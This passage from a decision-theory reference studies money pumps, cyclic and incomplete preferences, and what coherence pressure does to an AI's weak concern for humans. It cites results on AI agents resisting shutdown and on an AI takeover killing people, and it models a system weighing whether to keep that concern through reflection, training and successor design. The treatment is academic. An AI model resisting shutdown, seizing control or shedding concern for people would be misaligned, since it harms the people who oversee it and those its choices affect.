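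In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that no theorem establishes what this argument needs. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. These are transitivity, independence, completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and continuity (roughly, no option is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering). The theorem doesn't cover losses, and the money-pump arguments that do cover them need assumptions about how an agent chooses over time.

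One of those assumptions is separability. Gustafsson defends it as a principle of rational choice, but a prediction about AI requires assuming that advanced systems will actually follow it. Thornley finds that easy to doubt, since a system could avoid money pumps by taking into account options that are no longer available.

Some readers thought the title of Thornley's post claimed too much, and one of them replied with a small theorem. Let p(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from X to Y, and suppose the agent never loses money overall on a round trip. If p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both positive, then p(Z, X) must be negative, because otherwise the three payments would add up to a loss. The agent therefore can't have a cycle in which it would pay for every step. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent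 maximises expected utility.

Although the theorem concerns cycles, it does not apply to a resolute agent. It treats p as fixed by where the agent is and where it could go, but what a resolute agent will pay also depends on its plan. The theorem's author acknowledged that it leaves out any dependence on time.

### A policy for agents with gaps

Thornley's main target was completeness. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg or taking one away would not change that. The agent holds the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg less a dollar. Its preferences allow it to make both trades, and if it does, it loses a dollar for nothing.

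Thornley proposed preventing this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it will not accept the egg less a dollar.

Thornley proved that an agent with gaps never has to act against a preference to follow the policy if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction.

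Suppose that the agent turned down X at node 1 and must choose between Y and Z at node 2. The proof goes as follows:

1. The agent foresaw node 2. It would not have gone there if everything it could get there were worse than X, so at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
2. Suppose that the policy nevertheless makes the agent act against a preference. Then it forbids one option, say Y, and leaves the agent with Z, although Y ≻ Z.
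3. The policy forbids Y only because X ≻ Y.
4. By transitivity, X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z. Both Y and Z are then worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

The policy always leaves an agent with foresight something to choose. If the agent's preferences are also transitive, an assumption used only in step 4 of the proof, it does not prefer a forbidden option to the one it is left with. This holds in larger trees too, because with transitive preferences, anything worse than a forbidden option is also forbidden.

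*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) endorses Thornley's reply and reports that Petersen (2023) developed it into a formal rule of choice that protects agents with preference gaps from money pumps. John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something one strictly prefers. This policy protects the owner of the egg, but it would also keep them from getting the egg plus a dollar if they had to trade for the album first. It doesn't help against the 1955 pump, because an agent with cyclic preferences strictly prefers every option it trades for.

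### The same policy with a cycle

Thornley's policy does protect the agent in the example from the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A and can accept A−, B or C, offered in that order:

| Node | Offer | Already turned down | What the policy forbids | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | nothing | nothing | refuse, since refusing leads to A |
| 2 | B | A− | B, since A− ≻ B | refuse |
| 3 | C | A− and B | C, since B ≻ C | refuse and keep A |

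The policy permits A− at node 1, but the agent can foresee that it will keep A if it refuses. It therefore pays nothing.

At node 3, however, the agent has to keep A even though it prefers C. The proof fails here for a cycle because B ≻ C and C ≻ A do not imply B ≻ A, so the policy can forbid C and still permit A.

In a later forum discussion, Thornley acknowledged that the drawbacks of resolute choice depend on the money pump. An agent with cyclic preferences must at some point choose against a strict preference, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences needs its plan only to break ties. Another participant asked why choosing against a strict preference was a drawback, given that neither agent can be pumped. The difference matters for predictions about AI because it affects how stable the policy is. A system that reviews its own rules has no reason to drop one that only breaks ties,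 but at node 3, a system with cyclic preferences would get something it prefers by dropping the policy.

When preferences are cyclic, the policy can also forbid every available option. In Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers, suppose the agent takes C at the first stage and refuses B at the second. At the third stage, the exploiter offers B again. The policy forbids taking B because the agent has turned down A, and it forbids keeping C because the agent has turned down B. An agent that foresees this can refuse C at the first stage and take it at the second.

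Over a longer life, though, an agent may turn down A, B and C at different times, and it could then never choose any of them again. So the policy has to reset with each new series of offers, and something has to determine when a new series begins. Gaps in preferences cause a milder problem, because an agent that has chosen the egg over the album must from then on treat the egg as better than the album less a dollar. Thornley agreed that after enough varied decisions such an agent would act as if its preferences were complete, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

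The policy needs another change to handle uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down X for a more attractive gamble, and the gamble goes badly. The agent would now be better off swapping what it got for X minus a small payment, but the original policy forbids this. In the comments on the post, Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

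This amendment exposes an agent with cyclic preferences to the money pump with gambles that Gustafsson used against self-regulation. In that pump, the agent can pay 0.1 at the start to avoid a trade that it would otherwise pay 0.2 to make after learning the outcome. The amended policy would no longer apply by then, so it would not prevent the later trade. The agent foresees this and pays the 0.1, although it could have kept its original gamble for free by refusing both offers. A resolute agent could plan at the start to refuse both.

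Thornley also came to doubt that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance. One commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. If it picks C over A, it will then pay a penny to get B and another to get A. An agent that foresaw these trades would have picked A. Thornley conceded that the loss to an agent without this foresight may be a reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences. His policy would prevent the loss by forbidding B, but the agent would then have to keep C although it prefers B.

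Complete preferences also do not fully protect an agent that misjudges its future options. It may turn down A because it expects something better, then have to choose between A− and something even worse.

### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument about AI into three premises and rejects them all. The first, Exploitability, is that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss. The second, Avoidance, is that AI systems at least as capable as humans will not be exposed to such losses. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing these systems act as if maximising expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

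Bales rejects exploitability because nobody has found a sure loss for agents that violate continuity. That objection doesn't apply to agents with cyclic preferences, which can suffer a sure loss, so the dispute about cycles is mainly over avoidance. The case for avoidance is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will drop the less capable ones, and that AI will help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these efforts should make systems less exploitable.

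Bales points out that successful institutions can have cyclic preferences. When a company's directors vote, the majorities can form a cycle even if each director has a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's paradox. Many boards in competitive environments use majority voting anyway. Bales infers that cycles either do little harm in practice or come with advantages that outweigh the harm.

He also thinks that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. Vulnerability to them does no harm unless someone exploits it, and that person has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. If the cycle involved a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter would need a supply of it. People who want to take advantage of a system can also lie to it, threaten it or use information it lacks, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect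 against these tactics.

Consistency also has drawbacks. The work of making a system's preferences consistent could instead make the system better at something else, such as understanding financial markets. Deciding by expected utility is also computationally intractable if the system distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. A system with cyclic preferences that designs a successor with acyclic ones must give up something it wants.

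Bales concludes that the possibility of exploitation will push AI towards behaving more like an unexploitable agent, most strongly in situations that the system meets often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about what humans would be able to see, since both allow for inconsistencies where nobody is likely to find them.

Omohundro's much earlier talk contains a possible reply to the point about hypothetical exploitation. A system that examines itself can remove a fault before anyone discovers it. But Omohundro assumed that removing it would not take too many resources, which is one of the things Bales doubts.

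A better reply is that cycles can waste resources even if nobody exploits them. One participant in the discussion of Thornley's post imagined a system with cyclic preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it found all three in one room, it might walk between them forever. Such a system would do badly at most tasks, so ordinary training would tend to change it. But training could stop the walking by giving the system a policy of staying where it is, without changing its preferences. Similarly, a company board may avoid cycling through its options by treating a vote as settled until something changes, even though its majority preferences remain cyclic.

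Another critic argued that expected-utility maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably end up with something close to one. Thornley replied that this could well be right, but he denies that money pumps would turn a powerful agent into an expected-utility maximiser if it did not start as one. Following a policy also takes memory, since the agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one commenter asked whether it could put that memory to better use. A series of three offers requires very little memory.

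Bales argues that describing an agent as maximising expected utility is uninformative, because any behaviour fits that description if one divides outcomes finely enough. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may value each item most at a different time. Thornley makes a similar point about an AI system that keeps paying to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop, but it has no such reason if it cares about the sequence of trades. One therefore has to know what the system cares about to predict whether it will change its behaviour.

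A system can also ignore small differences without having cyclic preferences. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, such as a duty not to kill, that no amount of good can outweigh. The system would score each act by how well it is expected to respect these duties, round the score to the nearest multiple of some unit, and use the act's expected value to break ties. Very small risks of violating a duty then round to zero.

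These systems do not maximise expected value. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill Amber but save many others. If a different chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her. So whichever chamber is loaded, he should not fire. But if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should fire for the chance of saving many people. Together, these verdicts violate the sure-thing principle. Barrington nevertheless argues that such systems would face no pressure from their environment to become expected-value maximisers.

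The same method can remove the cycle from the example with scores. Suppose the agent rounds each main score to the nearest multiple of 2.5. A and C both round to 10 and B rounds to 7.5, so the agent ranks A and C above B and uses the weak aim to place C above A. The resulting order, C ≻ A ≻ B, reverses only the original preference B ≻ C. No fixed rate of exchange between the two aims could produce this order. The disadvantage is that the boundary at 8.75 is arbitrary, and a tiny difference on the main aim across it outweighs any difference on the weak one.

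Rounding could let a system split one forbidden risk into many permitted ones over time. To prevent this, Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the system has taken some of the risk. Its later choices would then depend on its past, so, like an agent that follows Thornley's policy, it would violate separability.

Whether people will be able to turn AI systems off also depends partly on whether those systems have consistent preferences. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Thornley showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will try to prevent their shutdown. Those conditions include transitive preferences and choice by backward induction. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences meets neither condition, so Thornley's result does not apply to it, although it might resist shutdown for other reasons.

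### Resolute choice and updateless decision theory

An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy that looked best before it received any evidence. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent learns nothing along the way, so an updateless agent and a resolute one can adopt and carry out the same plan. One participant in the forum discussion concluded that updatelessness removes most of the justification for the axioms of expected utility, including transitivity. Thornley preferred the term "resolute choice" because an agent can keep to a plan and still update its beliefs.

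The two approaches differ when evidence arrives before the agent has made a plan. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

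A resolute agent that hears about the game before the toss can plan to pay if the coin lands tails, and will follow that plan. If it first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails, it has no plan to follow and may keep its $100. An updateless agent pays in both cases, because it judges policies by the probabilities it started with. People who survived a risk in the Nottingham experiment were in a similar position to the resolute agent that hears late, since they had made no real decision beforehand. They did not choose as they would probably have planned to.

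How much the two approaches differ also depends on what resolve means. On some readings of McClennen's theory, resolve is an ability to make internal commitments, which requires the agent to have actually made a decision earlier. On others, it is a sensitivity to the wider decision problem, including branches the agent can no longer reach. The second reading is closer to updatelessness because it does not require the agent to have made a plan.

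Neither approach determines which option an agent with cyclic preferences should aim for. An updateless agent needs a best policy, but when the available policies lead to A, B, C and A−, none is best by its preferences. One participant suggested that the agent might stop searching after a set time. The outcome would then depend on the order in which it happened to consider its policies, unless it also used something like the uncovered-choice rule.

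The same discussion raised the question of whether a resolute agent is in effect an expected-utility maximiser, since any one series of its choices could have come from an agent with suitable utilities. Thornley replied that one has to compare different series. In the 1955 pump, an agent that plans to end with B will choose B over A− at the last node, but it will choose A− over B if those are the only options it ever gets. If B and A− are the same options in both cases, no set of utilities fits both choices. Someone who watches only one series may therefore miss the cycle.

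### Cycles in language models

Researchers have tested current language models for inconsistent preferences by asking them to make many separate choices between two options. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted such choices with a statistical model that gives each option a score and adds random noise to each comparison. If this model is right, the underlying scores cannot form a cycle, and any cycle in the answers comes from noise.

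Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise is a sufficient explanation. They gave seven language models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They gave every model all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings, and repeated this several times.

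If each option has a fixed score and the noise is independent, the choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time should choose X over Z at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this condition. In nearly all combinations of model and task, noise alone could not explain the shortfall. When they held the wording and order fixed, intransitivity was still statistically significant in every combination.

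A model can fail this test without a cycle, for instance by choosing X over Z only 65% of the time, but some of the failures were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several consistent rankings and uses one or another of them each time it answers. They estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking does all the work and 2 if two rankings share it equally:

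| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

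The estimates marked with an asterisk are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. Estimates near 5 are also uncertain because the method worked well in simulations only up to four rankings. For comparison, human answers to the moral dilemmas gave an estimate of 2.57, but they came from many different people.

A model that gives cyclic answers when comparing the populations of cities is making factual mistakes and does not have cyclic preferences about cities. Some of the inconsistency in answers about jokes and moral dilemmas may also come from unreliable judgment rather than cyclic preferences.

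If a model does switch between rankings, whether anyone can pump it depends on when it switches. Suppose it is equally likely to rank the options A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B. It will then prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. If it picks a ranking afresh for every offer in the 1955 pump and chooses myopically, it will accept all three offers with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it picks one ranking and uses it throughout, it will never accept all three, because no single ranking supports all three trades. Testing each pair separately cannot distinguish these two cases, because both produce the same two-thirds frequencies.

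In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that models chose much more consistently between investments. They gave twelve models sets of assets, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and required a single word or symbol as the answer. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. Trading off two numbers consistently may be much easier than trading off the features of a joke or a person.

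The models did less well when irrelevant features changed. Moving an asset to another position in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third asset clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of them to the other. This seldom reversed a preference unless the model was nearly indifferent. But it means that choices between pairs may not reliably predict what a model will do when A, B, C and A− are all available.

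Buchanan and Foster mention that a model with cyclic choices could lose its user's money to a money pump, but both they and Chawla and colleagues tested only single choices, not a series of trades. To test this directly, researchers would first establish that a model has cyclic preferences, then tell it about all three offers in the 1955 pump and let it trade. A myopic model would end with A−, a sophisticated one would stop at C, and a resolute one that aimed for B would refuse the last offer.

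## What a policy does to a weak preference

A policy can stop an agent from paying for A− without changing any of its preferences. But in the example with scores, two of the three preferences in the cycle depend on the weak aim. If that aim were a slight concern for humans, knowing that the agent still had it would do little to reassure people, who would want to know whether the agent still acted on it.

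### Would an AI care slightly about humans?

The question goes back to a 2023 exchange between the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano about what an AI that had taken control would do with people. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because people left alone might build a rival. Some readers expected an AI to care about people at least a tiny bit, enough to let them live. Soares answered that making even a tiny concern last in a very capable AI that reflects on its values is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

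Christiano replied in a comment on the post that even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh what an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by something like a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly an even chance of killing billions, mostly through conflict between AI systems, conflict during the takeover, or other preferences the AI might have.

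They continued under a second post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano focused on the desire for existing weak creatures to get what they want. He thought humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to this, although evolution was not directed at producing it. He saw no reason to expect a million times less of it in AI systems, which learn by imitating people who have this desire and are rewarded in training for seeming kind. He also thought that the messier and less coherent a mind's preferences are, the more likely some of them are kind.

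Soares mainly replied that an AI concerned with the preferences of weak creatures could satisfy them in many ways, and he expected most of these to go badly for existing people. The AI might grant wishes that ruin those who make them, or prefer an improved copy of humanity. He compared this to people who would preserve the environment but redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Christiano answered that people who try to help a creature usually notice if it hates the help, and then try something else. Soares became slightly more inclined to think that an AI might keep people and alter them.

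*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the companion site to Soares's book with Yudkowsky, puts his point in terms of weights. If an AI has picked up some humanlike values, it doesn't follow that it has all human values at a low weight and will act on them once its other aims are satisfied.

Christiano's case relies partly on AI systems having messy preferences, and coherence pressure would change those preferences. So he could be right that AI systems will have a slight concern for humans at first, but wrong that it will last. The example with scores can help us judge whether it will last, if we assume that the weak aim in the example is the right kind of concern for humans, but Soares doubts that assumption.

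### What each plan leaves for the weak aim

The following analysis is original to this reference. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A and can accept A−, B or C, offered in that order. Three plans avoid paying:

| Plan ends with | Preference it overrides | Main score | Weak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C ≻ A | 10 | 0 |
| C | B ≻ C | 9 | 1 |
| B | A− ≻ B, and with it A ≻ B | 8 | 2 |

The concern for humans gets no points under one plan, one point under another and two under the third. We can't tell which of these to expect just from knowing that the agent has these cyclic preferences and can't be exploited.

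Knowing which preferences the plan overrides does not help much either, because the plan to keep A and the plan to take C each override a preference that rests on the weak aim, but only one of them leaves that aim entirely unsatisfied.

The uncovered-choice rule permits all three plans, so something else has to pick one. If the agent breaks the tie by main score, it keeps A, and if it breaks the tie by weak score, it takes B. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down leads to A. The agent could also consider only plans whose results it prefers to the result of sophisticated choice, and then follow its preferences among those. Sophisticated choice leads to A− here. The agent prefers A and C, but not B, to A−, so it would choose between A and C and take C. In the 1955 pump, however, sophisticated choice leads to C, and the agent prefers only B to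 C, so the same method would give the weak aim two points.

In the Upfront Money Pump, even a myopic agent would do something for humans. It turns down A− and B because it prefers the A it already holds, and then swaps A for C. The pump works only on agents that look ahead. If the agent becomes sophisticated, its outcome changes from (9, 1) to (9.9, 0), where the second number is its score on the weak aim. If it then becomes resolute and plans to keep A, it recovers the 0.1 but not the point on the weak aim.

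### When the concern is cheap

In the example, each point gained on the weak aim lowers the agent's main score by a tenth. Christiano had much smaller losses in mind. Suppose C scored (9.99, 1) instead of (9, 1). The agent would prefer C to A and A−, because the gaps in main score are small and C is better on the weak aim. It would also prefer C to B, because the gap of 1.99 is above the threshold. Since C would be preferred to every other option, the cycle would be gone. A sophisticated agent would turn down A− and B and take C without paying for anything.

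The same is true whenever choosing C lowers the main score by less than 0.5. The agent then needs no policy to protect its concern for humans. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences would also take C if it valued a point on the weak aim at more than 0.01 points on the main one. Coherence pressure is therefore little threat to a concern that can be satisfied with a small loss on the main score. It is a threat when the concern calls for many small sacrifices that are each below the threshold but together exceed it.

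Soares's objection applies however few resources people take up. Suppose the agent could replace existing people with something that takes up fewer resources and satisfies its weak aim equally well, at (9.995, 1). This option ties with the low-resource version of C on the weak aim and is better on the main one, so the agent prefers it. If the replacement satisfies the weak aim better than real people do, the agent prefers it even more strongly. No plan or policy would help the people, because the agent would be doing what it wants.

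A policy that leaves weak preferences as they are would also preserve the ones people dislike. A participant in the second discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would not also have a trillionth part of other human traits, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies. Christiano agreed that an AI might well have preferences about humans that conflict with what those humans want.

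### Is following a plan the same as dropping the weak aim?

In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent that plans to keep A behaves the same way as one that has lost its weak aim altogether. The second agent ranks the options by main score alone, so it never wants anything but A and refuses all three offers.

The two agents choose differently if, on another day, each holds A and somebody offers to swap it for C, with no other offers to follow. The agent with the plan accepts, because its plan covered only the money pump and it still prefers C to A. (If the plan had revised its preferences, it might refuse.) The agent whose preferences changed refuses. A single new choice is therefore enough to distinguish a policy from a change of preference.

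But this requires the agent to decide anew each time. An agent that makes one plan for its whole future has decided what to do before the stranger arrives. Suppose it expects to face the choice between A and C a hundred times and adds up the scores. Always taking C gives it 900 on its main aim and 100 on its weak aim, while always taking A gives it 1,000 and 0.

By the agent's own rule, taking C once is better than never taking it, because the main totals differ by only 1. Taking it twice is better than taking it once for the same reason. But never taking it is better than taking it twice, because the main totals then differ by 2, so the cycle reappears among the plans. Never taking C beats every plan to take it three or more times, and also beats everything those plans beat, so the uncovered-choice rule excludes those plans and permits the agent to take C at most twice.

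| How the agent applies its rule | Times it takes C | Main total | Weak total |
|---|---|---|---|
| to each choice as it comes | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| to whole plans, by their totals | 0, 1 or 2 | 998 to 1,000 | 0 to 2 |
| to whole plans, by their averages | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| has no weak aim | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that plans its whole future by totals is thus almost indistinguishable from one that does not care about humans, even though it has kept all its preferences. If it compares averages instead, taking C every time loses only 1 point per choice, which is below the threshold, so the agent acts on its concern for humans every time. The agent's preferences between A, B and C do not determine whether it should use totals or averages. When acting on a concern means giving something up each time, the choice between totals and averages may matter more than whether the agent is resolute.

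### Would agents commit themselves to consistent preferences?

An agent that can plan its whole future might also rewrite its preferences so that it no longer needs a policy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to do this. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom, while John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They will never swap mushroom for anchovy, because John vetoes it, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David vetoes it.

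Both can gain if each gives up a veto. Suppose each values his favourite of these three toppings at 3, the next at 2 and the last at 1. They are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, which is worth 2 on average to David and 1.5 to John. If they give them up, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2.5 on average to David and 2 to John. The chance of anchovy is the same in both cases, so the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom.

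If one of the trades would come up more often than the other, the friends can toss a weighted coin to decide which vetoes to give up, so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. In an argument they presented as a sketch, Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with gaps of this kind would bind or modify itself until it was in effect maximising a single utility function. In their setup, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they share the same expectations about future offers.

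In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) argued that agents with gaps in their preferences don't need to fill them. Under his choice rule, they choose among the plans that are still acceptable, but never pick one that is worse than a plan they could have followed earlier. He proved that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices it may face never ends up with less than it could have had and never has to choose against a preference, so it has nothing to gain by filling its gaps.

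Petersen also considered whether the rule would fill the gaps anyway, by leaving the agent with fewer acceptable options as its choices accumulate. He argued that this does not happen when the agent knows the whole decision tree. He gave the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, it will predictably end up there, but it has not come to prefer hay. If options appear that the agent had not thought of, some gaps may close in practice, but Petersen proved a limit on how many.

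In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. He did not think it mattered for AI safety that the agent could have picked another plan. Petersen replied that it matters for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which needs an agent that does not mind which of several outcomes it gets. Wentworth's argument is stronger when the preference is a weak concern for humans, because people whose lives depend on an AI's choice between A and C gain nothing from its having regarded a plan to take C as equally acceptable.

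### From gaps to cycles

Neither argument fully applies to an agent with a cycle. Petersen assumes that no cycle contains a strict preference. His rule first eliminates every option to which the agent prefers another, which in the example eliminates A, B, C and A−. An agent can fill all the gaps in its preferences while keeping every preference it already has exactly when Petersen's assumption holds, so an agent with a cycle must give up a preference to become consistent.

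Wentworth and Lorell's argument also takes for granted that preferences do not run in a circle. Part of it survives, because an agent that would otherwise pay for A− has a reason to commit itself to something. But it cannot work out what to commit itself to by asking which change would be an improvement. Consider the three consistent orders that each reverse one link of the cycle:

| Order adopted | Link it reverses | Takes from A, B and C | Weak score |
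|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | C ≻ A | A | 0 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | B ≻ C | C | 1 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ B | B | 2 |

The agent's original preferences also form a cycle over these orders, since it prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Once it adopts one of them, though, it will judge by that order and see no reason to change again. How much weight its concern for humans gets would then depend on which order it happened to adopt first.

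An agent that adopts a policy still has all three preferences, so it can make a new plan if C turns out to be easier to get than it expected. It couldn't do this if it had given up its weak preference.

### Designing a successor

An AI system may also face this choice when it helps to train its successor. Bales notes that a system with cyclic preferences has a reason not to make its successor consistent. A consistent successor must lack one of the original preferences and may use resources to act against it. Suppose the successor has no weak aim and holds C, at (9, 1). It would give up 0.9 on the main score to swap C for A, which would leave it at (9.1, 0). The original system prefers C to this result, because the 0.1 gain on the main score is far below its threshold.

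This gives the original system a reason to pass its weak aim to a successor, but an equal reason to pass on the rest of the cycle. A successor with the order B ≻ C ≻ A, the most generous to humans, would pay to swap A for B, which the original system would also regard as a waste. Bales does not claim that this reason would determine what the system builds.

The argument's result can also change when the successor will make more than one choice, though this extension is original to this reference. Suppose the original system can build either a successor that always takes C over A or one that always keeps A, and compares the totals it expects from each. If the successor will face the choice once, the totals are (9, 1) and (10, 0), and the system prefers the successor that takes C. If it will face the choice twice, the totals are (18, 2) and (20, 0). The difference in the main aim is now 2,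 which is large enough for that aim to determine the preference, so the system prefers the successor that keeps A and does not care about humans.

So a system that would have made each small sacrifice itself may decline to build a successor that makes them. Designing a successor combines many small decisions into one large one, and a weak preference is outweighed when a lot is at stake for the main aim. The result is again the opposite if the system compares averages. Bales's reason is therefore strongest for successors with narrow tasks and for systems that judge a successor's choices one at a time.

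If the original system passes on the whole cycle, its successor will need a policy too. Without one, the successor may pay for A−, which won't advance the concern for humans either.

### Keeping a policy through reflection and training

Suppose an AI system reviews its policy, which leads to C. It would prefer a policy that leads to B, and would prefer one that leads to A over that. Because its preferences are cyclic, a review that followed them from one policy to the next would have no natural place to stop. The system can avoid this by not reopening the question, but then the concern for humans is secure only as long as the system keeps leaving the policy alone.

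The system can object to a policy that leads to B because its main aim loses two points, but it can object to a policy that leads to A or C only because the weak aim gets too little. If reflection tends to strengthen a system's main aim, the first policy it would abandon is the one that leads to B, which is the most generous to humans.

Reflection might also change the concern itself. One participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* doubted that concern for the weak creatures that happen to exist would survive much thought, in AI or in people. A mind might come to care more about possible creatures that it likes better. Christiano did not believe that people would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee where its reflection was heading and steer away from results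 that it found horrifying. The first participant replied that the process need not seem horrifying to whoever goes through it. He gave the example of people who have reasoned their way, by steps he finds horrifying, to hedonic utilitarianism, which judges everything by pleasure and pain.

A resolute agent could steer in this way by planning at the start to keep its concern, whatever it later came to think. But this requires more resolve than avoiding the money pump does, because in the pump the agent learns nothing new between making its plan and carrying it out. An agent that reflects may learn something it regards as a good reason to change its mind, and a plan that ruled this out would also stop it from correcting mistakes.

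Training could remove the concern without any reflection. Penalizing a system only for paying to keep A would give it no reason to favour any one of the three plans. But developers would presumably also reward it for doing well on its main task, where the plan to keep A scores one point more than the plan to take C and two more than the plan to take B. With enough training, the system would probably learn to keep A. It might do so by adopting a plan for such situations or by losing its weak aim, and the developers could tell which only by giving it a fresh choice between A and C.

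The size of the loss matters here as well. Christiano thought there would be almost no selection against a very slight kindness, because it barely affects how well a system performs. He accepted that a system would eventually stop being kind if kindness seriously handicapped it in training and the training went on long enough. He also saw some force in the point that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. With C at (9, 1), a system that takes C loses a tenth of its main score, and training would easily select against that. With C at (9.99, 1), it loses a thousandth, which might be too little for training to select against the concern.
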